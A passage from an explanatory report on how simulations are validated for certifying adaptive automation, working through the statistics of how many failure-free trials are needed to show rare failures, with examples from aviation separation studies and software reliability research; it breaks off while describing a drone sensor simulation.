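# Validating simulations for the certification of adaptive automation, and why complexity raises the number of trials

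## What are adaptive automation, certification and a validated simulation?

Adaptive automation changes its behaviour, or its share of a task, while it is running. An ordinary autopilot holds the altitude the pilot has set, whereas an adaptive one might take over control of the altitude because the pilot seems overloaded and give it back ten minutes later.

Before such a system can carry passengers or help run a reactor, an authority has to certify it, which means deciding that it meets the safety requirements for operation. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, says safety assurance rests on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before anyone operates it. Automation that changes as it runs is harder to predict. One remedy is to test it in a great many situations.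 Tests with real aircraft are slow, expensive and, in the situations of most interest, dangerous, so most tests take place in simulation. Someone then has to validate the simulation, which means checking it against reality.

### Two senses of "adaptive"

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call automation adaptive when the division of work between machine and crew changes during operation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines it as a "dynamic, real-time change in the degree of automation" in response to a change in the situation, such as high operator workload or poor task performance. With ordinary automation, designers settle the division of labour once. An adaptive system has several configurations, each a defined set of responsibilities for the machine and the crew, and triggers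 that switch it between them. The trigger may be an operator's command, the operator's condition (such as fatigue), the operator's performance, the state of the plant, a particular event, or a combination of these.

Some authors use "adaptive" only for changes that the system makes on its own, and call changes that an operator requests "adaptable". O'Hara and Higgins treat an operator's request as another trigger for adaptive automation. Changes that the system makes on its own are a greater safety concern, because the research O'Hara and Higgins review found that operators monitor mode changes poorly and are often unaware of them.

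People who only watch a machine tend to lose track of the situation, grow complacent and forget their manual skills. Adaptive automation might prevent this by giving them more to do in quiet periods. O'Hara and Higgins found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also seemed to help operators notice and recover from automation failures, though there was little research on this.

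Control engineers use "adaptive" differently. For Wilkinson and colleagues, a system is adaptive if an active feedback process changes its behaviour. The system collects data on its own performance, analyses them, selects a change to its parameters, makes the change, and measures again. An example is a flight controller that retunes its own gains (the numbers that set how hard it moves the control surfaces for a given error) after damage has altered how the aircraft responds. A controller that looks up its gains in a table by airspeed and temperature does not qualify, however much its behaviour varies, because engineers filled in the table beforehand. Anyone with the table can predict what that controller will do, whereas predicting the self-tuning controller also requires knowing its learning history. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, civil aviation had not yet used adaptive systems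 of this kind as of 2016. If engineers use a learning algorithm to produce a design and then freeze it, the system does not adapt in flight.

The two senses of "adaptive" only partly overlap. A function that switches between two preset configurations when workload rises is adaptive by O'Hara and Higgins's definition, but not on a strict reading of the feedback definition, because it only selects from a preset list. A self-tuning flight controller changes its control law, while the pilot's job may stay the same. From here on, "adaptive automation" covers both senses, because in either case the system under test may change from one minute to the next.

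### An invented cockpit function

In this invented example, a pilot is flying an airliner by hand. Every second, a cockpit function estimates her workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using her heart rate and control movements. When the estimate rises above 70, the function takes over control of altitude and sounds a tone. When the estimate drops below 70, the function sounds another tone and returns control of altitude to her. She controls everything else throughout, including heading, speed and the radio.

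This function has two configurations, and its trigger is the operator's condition. The figure of 70 is what O'Hara and Higgins call an invoking threshold, the point at which the trigger causes a shift between configurations. They note that if the measured quantity drifts above and below the threshold every few seconds, the configuration changes just as often. Physiological measures make this problem worse because they rise and fall quickly.

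The function could also fail in a way that is harder to notice than flipping. It might hand altitude control back to the pilot while she is talking to a controller, and if she misses the tone, nobody would be holding the altitude for half a minute. This would usually be harmless, but it could be dangerous close to the ground or to other traffic.

A second version of the function learns each pilot's normal heart rate and adjusts the threshold accordingly. This version is adaptive in both senses, and its behavior on a given day depends partly on what it recorded on earlier days.

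### Verification, validation and accreditation

The definitions here come from the US Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). A model is a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, and a simulation is a method for implementing a model over time. The simulation environment for a piece of automation consists of all the models in which it runs (vehicle or plant, sensors, surroundings, people) and the software that connects them.

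A very small model is enough to show the difference between the three terms. Petty, in *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, a set of teaching slides, uses the height of an object thrown straight up:

h = −16t² + vt + s

Here h is the height in feet after t seconds, v is the starting speed and s is the starting height. Petty turns the formula into a program of about a dozen lines, with v = 100 and s = 1,000.

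Verification is the process of determining that a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. For the falling object, that means checking that the program computes the formula. After one second the height should be −16 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,084 feet, and the program does give 1,084. Had the programmer typed a plus sign in front of the 16, verification would catch it, and nobody would need to throw anything. (The comment at the top of Petty's program has the height and the speed the wrong way round. This does no harm to the output, but it is the sort of slip that verification exists to find.)

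Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Here, that requires timing real drops from a tower. The timed drops serve as the referent, the department's word for the body of knowledge about the thing that the model represents. The formula gives a landing time of 11.63 seconds and a speed of about 270 feet per second. That will be fairly close for a heavy steel ball, but a tennis ball never gets near that speed because of air resistance, which the formula leaves out. The same program can therefore be free of errors and valid for the steel ball, yet invalid for the tennis ball.

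Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. For example, the safety officer of a test range might approve Petty's program for calculating how long to keep people clear after someone releases a steel weight, but that approval would not cover parachutes. Petty calls accreditation a management decision rather than a technical process, and says the model's developer does not normally make it. The authority may mistakenly reject a valid model, accept an invalid one, or accept one that is irrelevant to the question. Petty considers the first mistake less serious than the other two.

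The Department of Defense defines accreditation as an "official certification" of the model, so the two terms could be confused. In this report, authorities accredit simulations and certify aircraft, reactors and other operational systems. An accredited simulation can show that an aircraft should not be certified.

A simulation's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with reality and found it close enough. Describing a simulation as "validated" tells readers little unless the description names the use and the domain. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows an authority to accredit a simulation only after it has been verified and validated for the intended region of operating conditions, because it may be valid under some conditions and not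 others. In *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, Hall and Turner (2025), who do this work for the US Navy, object to treating validation as a one-time approval. They compare verification and validation to gradually shining a light on the simulation, and accreditation to deciding that there is enough light to proceed.

### Fidelity, complexity and validity

Fidelity is how much detail of the real system a simulation reproduces. Complexity is how many parts, inputs and interactions the simulation has. Validity is how close its answers come to the real ones for a stated use. Some engineers use "fidelity" to mean the closeness of the answers, which is confusing because a more detailed simulation can give less accurate answers.

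Adding air resistance to the falling-object formula raises its fidelity but doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. With the right drag figure, the answers for a tennis ball improve greatly. But if the programmer enters the drag of a feather by mistake and runs the program for a steel ball, the answers are far worse than those of the simpler formula. In Hall and Turner's checklist, fidelity counts towards a simulation's capability, while agreement with the real world counts towards its accuracy. A credible simulation needs enough of both capability and accuracy.

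Complexity usually increases with fidelity, but a simulation can be complex without being detailed. For example, fifty crudely modelled aircraft in the same simulated airspace can interact in many ways. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (US National Research Council, 1998) reports that it was not unusual for a computer simulation in defence testing to have hundreds or thousands of variable inputs and dozens of outputs of interest.

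The details a simulation needs depend on its use. The University of York's *Using simulation*, guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, gives the example of a simulation for testing a vehicle's sensing. Such a simulation has to closely match the raw signals of the real sensors and model how the environment affects them, but it doesn't need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. For the invented altitude function, a realistic runway adds fidelity but may not improve validity if the simulated heart rate bears no relation to a real one.

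### Computers, pilots and hardware

A simulation can run entirely on a computer. For the altitude function, this requires the function's own software and models of the aircraft, the weather and traffic, and the pilot, whose simulated heart rate rises when the simulated radio gets busy. Nobody has to be present, so with enough computing power thousands of flights can run overnight. The weakness is that the function is responding to a model of a pilot rather than a real one.

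Alternatively, a real pilot sits at the controls of a mock cockpit while a computer simulates the aircraft and the view. The workload is then a real person's, though it may not fully match that of real flight because the pilot knows that the aircraft cannot crash. Such runs take as long as the flights they represent, and pilots are scarce and get tired, so there are far fewer of them. Certifiers have nonetheless relied on piloted simulators for decades. AGARD (1994), NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, saw steadily increasing use of them for official clearance of parts of the flight envelope (the range of conditions in which an aircraft may fly) and of system malfunctions. AGARD thought the trend natural and desirable, but noted that certification authorities lacked guidance on standards and validation.

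Engineers can also connect the actual flight computer to a simulation that feeds it artificial sensor signals while it sits on a bench. This is called hardware-in-the-loop simulation, and it can expose timing or electronic faults that a software copy of the computer would not have. A test may combine hardware with a live pilot.

Military writers sort simulations into "constructive" (computer only), "live" (real people with real equipment) and "virtual". The National Research Council uses "virtual" to mean hardware-in-the-loop, while others use it for real people operating simulated equipment, so plain descriptions are safer.

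Leaving people out of a test can hide failures. The National Research Council reports that the command launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile averaged 482 hours between mission failures in one laboratory test, without soldiers handling it, but only 32 hours in the first operational test, with typical handling by troops. The comparison is imperfect because an earlier laboratory test, also without soldiers, had given only 63 hours. Still, the Council reasonably worries that simulations will often miss failures that appear only in real use, because developers build them largely from laboratory data and experience with related systems.

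### The researcher's question and the certifier's

Researchers and certifiers can use the same simulator for different purposes. Investigative research looks for effects, compares designs or looks for failures, without claiming that a system meets a safety requirement. For example, a researcher might have twenty pilots fly the same approach with and without the altitude function, to see whether they hold their altitude better with it. If three of them miss the hand-back tone, that finding is also useful, arguably more so, because it gives the designers something to fix.

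The certifier asks whether the failure rate is below the required level, which in this example is fewer than one unnoticed hand-back in a million flights (another invented figure). Three misses by twenty pilots in one hard scenario do not settle that, and no misses would not settle it either. A trial is one run of the system through one scenario, scored for whether the unnoticed hand-back occurred. The certifier will need many trials because this is a rare behaviour, meaning that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it. The trials give an upper bound on the failure rate, with a confidence level. A confidence level of 95 per cent means that if people repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated the bound each time, it would hold in 95 per cent of the repeats.

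The certifier also needs a better simulation, or at least better evidence about it. According to the National Research Council, a simulation needs more validation when it is used to design tests than when it is used for training, and more still when it is used to evaluate the test results. Hall and Turner base the amount of evidence needed on the consequences of a wrong decision, so a simulation needs a lot of evidence if someone might die because of one.

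More trials cannot supply that support. In its manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from unknown but constant errors and does not depend on the number of samples. For the certifier, the most important systematic part is simulation error, the difference between the failure rates in the simulation and in the world. If the simulated pilot always hears the tone, a billion simulated flights will produce no unnoticed hand-backs, however often real pilots miss it.

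## How many trials does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Suppose for now that the altitude function fails exactly as often in simulated flights as in real ones. The certifier still has to decide how many simulated flights to ask for. The requirement in the invented example was fewer than one unnoticed hand-back in a million flights. A million simulated flights without a failure would not show this, because a function that fails on average once in a million flights has a 37 per cent chance of producing the same result.

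### A run without failures

Let p be the failure rate per trial that the certifier wants to rule out. A system that fails at exactly this rate gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The certifier picks a small number h, the risk she will accept of passing such a system, and solves for n:

(1 − p)^n = h

A system with a failure rate above p has an even smaller chance of a clean run. After n trials without a failure, she can therefore claim that the rate is below p, at a confidence level of 1 − h. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

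n ≈ −ln(h)/p

For 95 per cent confidence, h is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Showing that the failure rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which is known as the "rule of three". The altitude function needs about three million flights. The approximation is close even for fairly common failures. At p = 0.01, the exact answer is 299 trials and the rule gives 300.

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, but making h ten times smaller adds only 2.3/p trials. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent increases the number of trials from 3/p to 4.6/p.

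A system must be considerably better than the requirement to be likely to pass this test. If its true failure rate is half of p, it gets through 3/p trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time, and if the rate is a tenth of p, it does so 74 per cent of the time. The rule of three therefore protects the public from bad systems, but a manufacturer with a fairly good system will often fail the test.

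### What a failure costs

One failure need not end the test, but it makes the test longer. The certifier now needs enough trials that a system with rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of failing once or not at all. For rare failures the number of failures is close to a Poisson distribution with mean m = np, so she solves

e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05

Solving for m gives 4.74, so a test with one failure needs about 4.7/p trials. With two failures, the term in brackets becomes 1 + m + m²/2 and the number of trials rises to 6.3/p. For the altitude function, that is 4.7 million flights with one failure and 6.3 million with two.

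These figures assume that the testers fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose they plan for 3/p trials, see one failure, and extend the test to 4.7/p. A system with a failure rate of exactly p then has two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

The calculations above only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and measuring the rate takes many more trials. If the true rate is p and there are n trials, the relative standard error of the estimated rate (its typical error as a share of the rate itself) is about 1/√(np). An error of 10 per cent therefore requires 100/p trials, with about a hundred failures among them, which is 33 times as many trials as the rule of three requires. Safer systems need more trials because p is smaller. If the altitude function fails once in ten million flights, measuring that rate to within 10 per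 cent takes a billion simulated flights, unless the testers use a method such as importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and corrects for it afterwards.

### From an aviation goal to a rate per flight

Regulators sometimes state their goals as a number of incidents over a period of time instead of a rate per trial. *Verifying Algorithms for Autonomous Aircraft by Simulation* (White, 2010), a NASA study, started from the Federal Aviation Administration's recently expressed goal of no more than three incidents, of all types, over three years. With about ten million flights a year, this comes to at most one incident per ten million flights.

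The simplest reading is that the expected number of incidents in a year should be one, which makes p one in ten million. If all flights are alike and independent, the chance of no more than one incident in N = 10,000,000 flights is then

(1 − p)^N + Np(1 − p)^(N−1) = 0.7358

That leaves a 26 per cent chance of two or more incidents in a year. With the three-year version, the chance of more than three is higher, at 35 per cent. An airspace exactly as safe as the goal seems to require will therefore miss it quite often by chance alone.

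A regulator who wants to meet the goal in most years has to demand a lower rate. White considers it reasonable to accept a 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 chance of missing the goal. For a 1 in 10 chance of missing the three-year goal, p has to be 5.8 in 100 million.

There are also other types of incident. White simulated loss of separation, which means that two aircraft come closer to each other than the rules allow, but every other type counts towards the same total. He deals with this by grouping flights according to the causes present. Let C₁ be the circumstances that can lead to the first type of incident and A₁ the incident itself, and so on up to K types. The regulator needs

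P(A₁|C₁)P(C₁) + … + P(A_K|C_K)P(C_K) ≤ p

If the probabilities of the circumstances add up to no more than 1, it is enough to show that each P(Aᵢ|Cᵢ) is at most p. We can then simulate each type separately and start every trial in the dangerous circumstances.

This method is cautious. If all the dangerous circumstances together arose on only one flight in a hundred, the failure rate in those circumstances could be a hundred times higher and still meet the goal, and each simulation would need a hundredth of the trials. But that calculation requires knowing how often the circumstances arise, and White says a precise analysis would take an encyclopedic knowledge of incidents and their causes, which he did not have.

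Running many separate simulations also raises the confidence level that each one needs. If each of 100 simulations has a chance h of misleading the regulator, the chance that at least one does may be as high as 100h. Keeping the overall chance within a given limit therefore requires an h a hundred times smaller than that limit.

White still has to choose the overall confidence level. He holds that the quality of the experiment should match the quality of the result, so a claim that a probability is below p should carry a risk of error no greater than p. With 100 types of incident, h becomes p/100. For p = 5.8 in 100 million, −ln(h) is 21.3 and the required number of trials is about 370 million. The table gives White's counts, and its last column applies the rule of three to the same values of p.

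| Requirement | p per flight | Trials, 100 incident types | Trials, 1,000 incident types | Trials at 95% confidence (3/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incident a year expected | 10 in 100 million | 210 million | 230 million | 30 million |
| 10% chance of more than 1 in a year | 5.3 in 100 million | 400 million | 450 million | 57 million |
| 1% chance of more than 1 in a year | 1.5 in 100 million | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 200 million |
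| 10% chance of more than 3 in 3 years | 5.8 in 100 million | 370 million | 410 million | 52 million |
| 1% chance of more than 3 in 3 years | 2.7 in 100 million | 820 million | 900 million | 111 million |

Going from 100 to 1,000 types of incident adds only about a tenth to the number of trials, because the count depends on the logarithm of the number of types. For the same reason, White's very high confidence takes fewer extra trials than one might expect. Confidence of 95 per cent would have needed 52 million trials, about a seventh of his 370 million, but the risk of error in each simulation would have been 1 in 20 instead of about 1 in 1.7 billion.

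Probably nobody needs that much confidence. With 100 incident types, 95 per cent for each simulation is certainly too little, since about five of the hundred would be expected to give misleading results if every system were exactly at its limit. An overall confidence of 95 per cent would need h = 0.0005 for each simulation, which comes to about 131 million trials. The rest of the 370 million trials reduce the risk of bad luck in the random numbers far below any plausible doubt about the simulation itself.

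### What White simulated

In White's scenario, two aircraft approach each other at 600 knots and have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. One turns 45 degrees towards the other, flies about 14 nautical miles, straightens out for 20, and then turns back to its original path. White proved on paper that this manoeuvre keeps the aircraft apart if both fly it perfectly. The simulation tests whether it still works when they do not. Every second, a control law corrects each aircraft's course, while random turbulence pushes it off course.

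He ran eight experiments of 370 million trials each, covering every combination of three turbulence settings. The turbulence was either mild or ten times stronger, either the same for both aircraft or independent, and either unrelated from one second to the next or partly carried over. None of the nearly three billion trials produced a loss of separation.

Results without failures like these don't show how close the aircraft came to failing, so White ran another million trials for each combination and recorded the closest approach. In the harshest case, the closest approach averaged about 10.1 nautical miles with a standard deviation of 0.6, which puts the 5-mile limit more than eight standard deviations below the average. With margins that wide, even one loss of separation in the main experiments would have been surprising.

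The margins also owe something to what White left out. His assumptions were:

- There are only two aircraft.
- Both fly at the same constant speed.
- Neither changes altitude.
- There is no error in the measured positions and headings.
- There is no decision to make about which aircraft manoeuvres, or how.
- The aircraft approach each other. Nearly coincident courses, on which a simple sidestep may not keep them apart, are absent.
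- Turbulence follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so there is no steady wind.
- The points of closest approach are spread evenly, because White did not know how real traffic is distributed.

This list doesn't include a pilot because the control law takes the pilot's place. In *An Aircraft Separation Algorithm with Feedback and Perturbation*, a book-chapter version of the study, White says that the law could represent either control with a pilot in the loop or future automatic control. That may be acceptable for a separation manoeuvre, but it would not be for the altitude function, whose dangerous failure is a pilot missing a tone. Real pilots could not fly the trials instead, because each trial covers about 320 seconds of flight, and 370 million of them would take one simulator about 3,750 years of running around the clock.

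White's desktop computer ran 370 million trials in 25 hours, about 4,000 encounters a second, in a slow interpreted language. He concludes that it is feasible to simulate a scenario 1,000 to 10,000 times more complex. Running for half a year instead of 25 hours would allow about 175 times as much computation, and using 10 to 100 computers would raise that to between 1,750 and 17,500 times, before any gain from faster machines or better programs.

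The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that complexity increases only the computing time per trial, not the number of trials. A more complex environment may also require more trials. White says that the margin is not enough to include every detail in a global setting, and that finding out which details matter would take a sensitivity analysis.

Adding realism quickly used up part of the margin. In *An Initial Examination for Verifying Separation Algorithms by Simulation*, White, Neogi and Herencia-Zapana gave the aircraft different speeds, added errors to their satellite-derived positions, and had the algorithm decide whether and how to manoeuvre. They planned for 15 million flights a year, which lowered p to 3.5 in 100 million and raised the number of trials to 620 million. These took nine days on a desktop computer. If the two computers were comparable, each trial took about five times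 as long as before. White and colleagues also point out that loss of separation is not a catastrophe, and that regulators are unlikely to hold it to such a high standard.

### Testing for catastrophic failures

Showing that a failure is rare enough takes many more trials when the failure would destroy an aircraft. Engineers most often quote a limit of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this as a reasonable requirement. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

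Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They take a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10 copies they would wait 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years. A single failure would still be very weak evidence about the rate. By the rule of three, testers would need 30 billion hours without a failure to show that the rate is this low.

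Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't make the method practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. Each repair seemed to reduce the failure rate by a roughly constant factor. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini say that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the software for a long time without seeing a failure.

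One calculation gives a million years and White's gives 25 hours, partly because White's target was less strict but mostly because his simulation ran much faster. His program simulated 320 seconds of flight in about a quarter of a millisecond, which is 1.3 million times faster than real time. At that speed, one desktop computer could simulate ten billion hours of flight in less than a year. The program was this fast because it ran only a few equations, whereas Butler and Finelli had in mind the actual flight software. They considered faster testing but doubted that it would help much, because real-time software usually takes up most of its computer's capacity already, and something has to check whether each answer is right.

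Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their twenty-year retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. They say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that feeds in the test cases and the software that judges the results are completely trustworthy. They add that the highest reliability anyone can validate depends on the system, the evidence available, and how much testing someone is prepared to pay for. A common misreading of their earlier paper was that it set a fixed limit for all software, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

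Some authorities have responded by not requiring a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the avionics software guidance of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. In their critical paraphrase, a very low failure probability is required but nobody can prove it, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". The British nuclear industry's guidelines instead never assumed that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need more safety than that have to get it from separate protection systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another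 part acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Counting evidence from before the test

In practice, the certifier knows something about the system before the trials begin, perhaps because engineers have analysed the code in detail or because an earlier version has flown for years. The discussion so far has left out this knowledge, but Bayesian statistics can include it. The certifier expresses her beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results.

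Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

To represent complete ignorance, they set a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a survival probability of t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing would therefore have an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours would require testing for a billion hours without a failure.

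With a = 1 and a larger b, the formula behaves as if the system had completed b failure-free hours before the test started. For trials, the rule of three similarly becomes n ≈ 3/p − b, where b is the number of clean trials the prior is worth. The 95 per cent is now the assessor's degree of belief that the rate is below p, rather than a statement about repeated experiments. If what the certifier knows about the altitude function is worth two million clean flights, only one million remain.

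The two million is hard to justify. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants an even chance that a system will survive a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe that it has that chance before she starts testing. A good record in earlier projects provides limited support. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the assessor began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, there is still a one in ten chance that the ninth falls short. Bayesian methods reduce the number of trials, but evidence collected elsewhere has to justify every trial they save.

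Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to stop assessors from fooling themselves by choosing a convenient prior. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as a 50 per cent probability that the failure rate is below some value, and the method uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derived a general solution for the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing.

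Their result for a test without failures applies to the altitude function. Suppose the certifier is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most one in a million, but cannot justify any more specific belief. The simulation then completes a million flights without a failure. In the worst case, the probability that the next million flights will also be free of failures rises from 33 per cent before the test to only 36 per cent after it. More testing could not raise it above 37 per cent, because her stated beliefs allow for a rate of exactly one in a million.

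Now suppose she can also defend a 50 per cent probability that the rate is below one in 100 million. The same million flights raise the worst-case figure from 64 to 82 per cent. The test is much more useful here because it can support her belief in a very low rate. A single failure would remove this benefit, because the worst prior can place all of that 50 per cent on a rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. After that, no number of failure-free flights can raise the worst-case figure above 37 per cent.

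The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed as well as the evidence. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, so an assessor cannot pick one pessimistic prior and reuse it for every claim.

The most tempting source of prior evidence is operation somewhere else. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the conservative method to an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely in one area and is about to enter a related one. The assessor gives the earlier record a reduced weight and combines it with partial prior knowledge and evidence from the new area. This approach is sensible, and it makes the assumed similarity between the areas explicit so that others can challenge it. But the assessor still has to choose the weight, and one who overestimates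 how alike the two areas are will require too few trials.

### What the independence assumption does

The formula (1 − p)^n is only correct if the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure. In simulation, it is easy to violate these conditions without noticing. Suppose a team produces its three million simulated flights by replaying 30,000 different flights a hundred times each, with tiny changes in the wind. If the changes never affect whether the pilot hears the tone, the team has run only 30,000 independent trials. The rule of three then gives a limit of one failure in 10,000 flights, rather than one in a million.

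According to Salako and Muhammad, earlier work with a model that allows successive results to depend on each other showed that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect on conservative estimates. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time would require even more testing, because the testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each point in the mission.

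The trials also have to resemble real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its estimates on the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in service. If a third of simulated flights have a talkative air traffic controller but two thirds of real flights do, the trials may give the wrong failure rate even if they are independent.

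Estimating two rates separately and multiplying them takes far fewer trials than measuring a rare combination directly, but the result is reliable only if the two events are independent. Suppose the function hands back control while the pilot is talking on one flight in a thousand, and pilots miss one tone in a thousand overall. A few thousand trials would be enough to check that each figure is about right, and multiplying them gives one unnoticed hand-back in a million flights. But a pilot who is talking is more likely to miss a tone. If she misses one in ten while talking, the true rate is one in 10,000.

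Butler and Finelli found the same flaw in a popular method for making software reliable, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

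A test of reasonable length also cannot show that such failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably not produce a joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a rate of three failures in ten billion hours, about 300 times too low.

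## Why does a more complex environment need more trials?

White assumed that a more complex scenario would take longer to compute but would not need more trials, and he was right for the question he asked. Complexity raises the number of trials when the certifier wants to know more than just the overall failure rate, or when each trial provides less information than it seems to.

### One overall failure rate

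Suppose the simulation for the altitude function has six variables, including wind, traffic and radio chatter. Before each flight, the computer draws a value for every variable, with the same frequencies as in real service. Each flight ends either with or without an unnoticed hand-back, and this remains true if engineers add six hundred more variables. The rule of three depends only on the failure rate that the certifier wants to rule out, so she still needs three million clean flights to rule out a rate of one in a million.

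The relative standard error of a measured rate, about 1/√(np), does not depend on the number of variables either. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters has the same margin of error whether people have three reasons for their vote or three hundred. Random sampling of this kind is called the Monte Carlo method, and a large part of its appeal is that its error does not depend on the number of variables. A tester who instead tries every combination of ten values per variable needs a million runs for six variables and a trillion for twelve.

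*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), a perspective article on robots and automated vehicles, distinguishes two difficulties. The "curse of dimensionality" is the explosive growth in the number of possible situations as variables are added. The "curse of rarity" is that dangerous events happen so seldom that most data contain little information about them. The figure of three million flights results entirely from rarity. According to the article, automated driving suffers from both problems.

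The objection holds only if the trials have the same mix of conditions as real service. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of self-driving software in simulation, for adding up failures in ordinary, critical and abnormal test cases without explaining how the number of cases of each kind relates to their frequency on real roads. The total may still be useful for ranking, but it does not estimate how often a car would fail in any particular place.

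### A separate claim for each condition

A low overall failure rate can hide a combination of conditions in which the function often fails. Suppose each of the six variables has three levels (low, medium and high), which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and that all of them are equally common. The certifier's limit is now one failure in 10,000 flights. The function could fail on one flight in 14 in a single combination, never fail in the others, and still meet the limit.

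That may be acceptable if every aircraft meets every combination equally often. But an airline based at a busy, windy airport might meet the bad combination every afternoon. If the certifier does not know the mix of combinations, or expects it to change, she has to show that the rate is below the limit in each one, because every flight could meet the worst.

Showing that with 95 per cent confidence for each combination takes 30,000 trials without a failure per combination, or about 22 million for all 729. To have 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, the risk of error in each has to be 0.05/729, which raises the number of trials to about 96,000 per combination and 70 million in total.

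| Variables with three levels | Combinations | Trials for one overall claim | Trials at 95% for each combination | Trials at 95% for all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 30,000 | 810,000 | 1.7 million |
| 6 | 729 | 30,000 | 22 million | 70 million |
| 12 | 531,441 | 30,000 | 16 billion | 86 billion |

At the speed of White's program, 70 million trials would take less than five hours, and 86 billion would take about eight months. Few simulations are that fast, and twelve is a small number of variables.

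The number of combinations also depends on how finely the variables are divided. Six variables have 729 combinations with three levels each, but 15,625 with five. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite two counts from automated driving. One researcher arrived at 10³¹ possible test cases for an example set of scenarios and proposed a method that would reduce them to 120 million. Another group counted 1.8 × 10³⁷ for an overtaking assistant. Steimle and his co-authors warn that these figures rest on many assumptions. They count possible combinations, many of which probably make no difference to safety.

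### Costello's 729 runs

Costello (2020), a US naval officer, ran a full grid of six variables with three levels each in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*. He simulated an unarmed drone that watches the ground for friendly troops while a hostile aircraft flies straight at it from 60 nautical miles away. The drone should withdraw temporarily when the aircraft is 20 miles away and leave for good at 10 miles. Its radar and infrared sensor each have errors in azimuth (horizontal direction), elevation and range. Costello set the standard deviation of each of these six errors to 3, 5 or 7 (in degrees or nautical miles) and ran every combination once. In each run he recorded how far the drone's estimate of the aircraft's position was from the true position.

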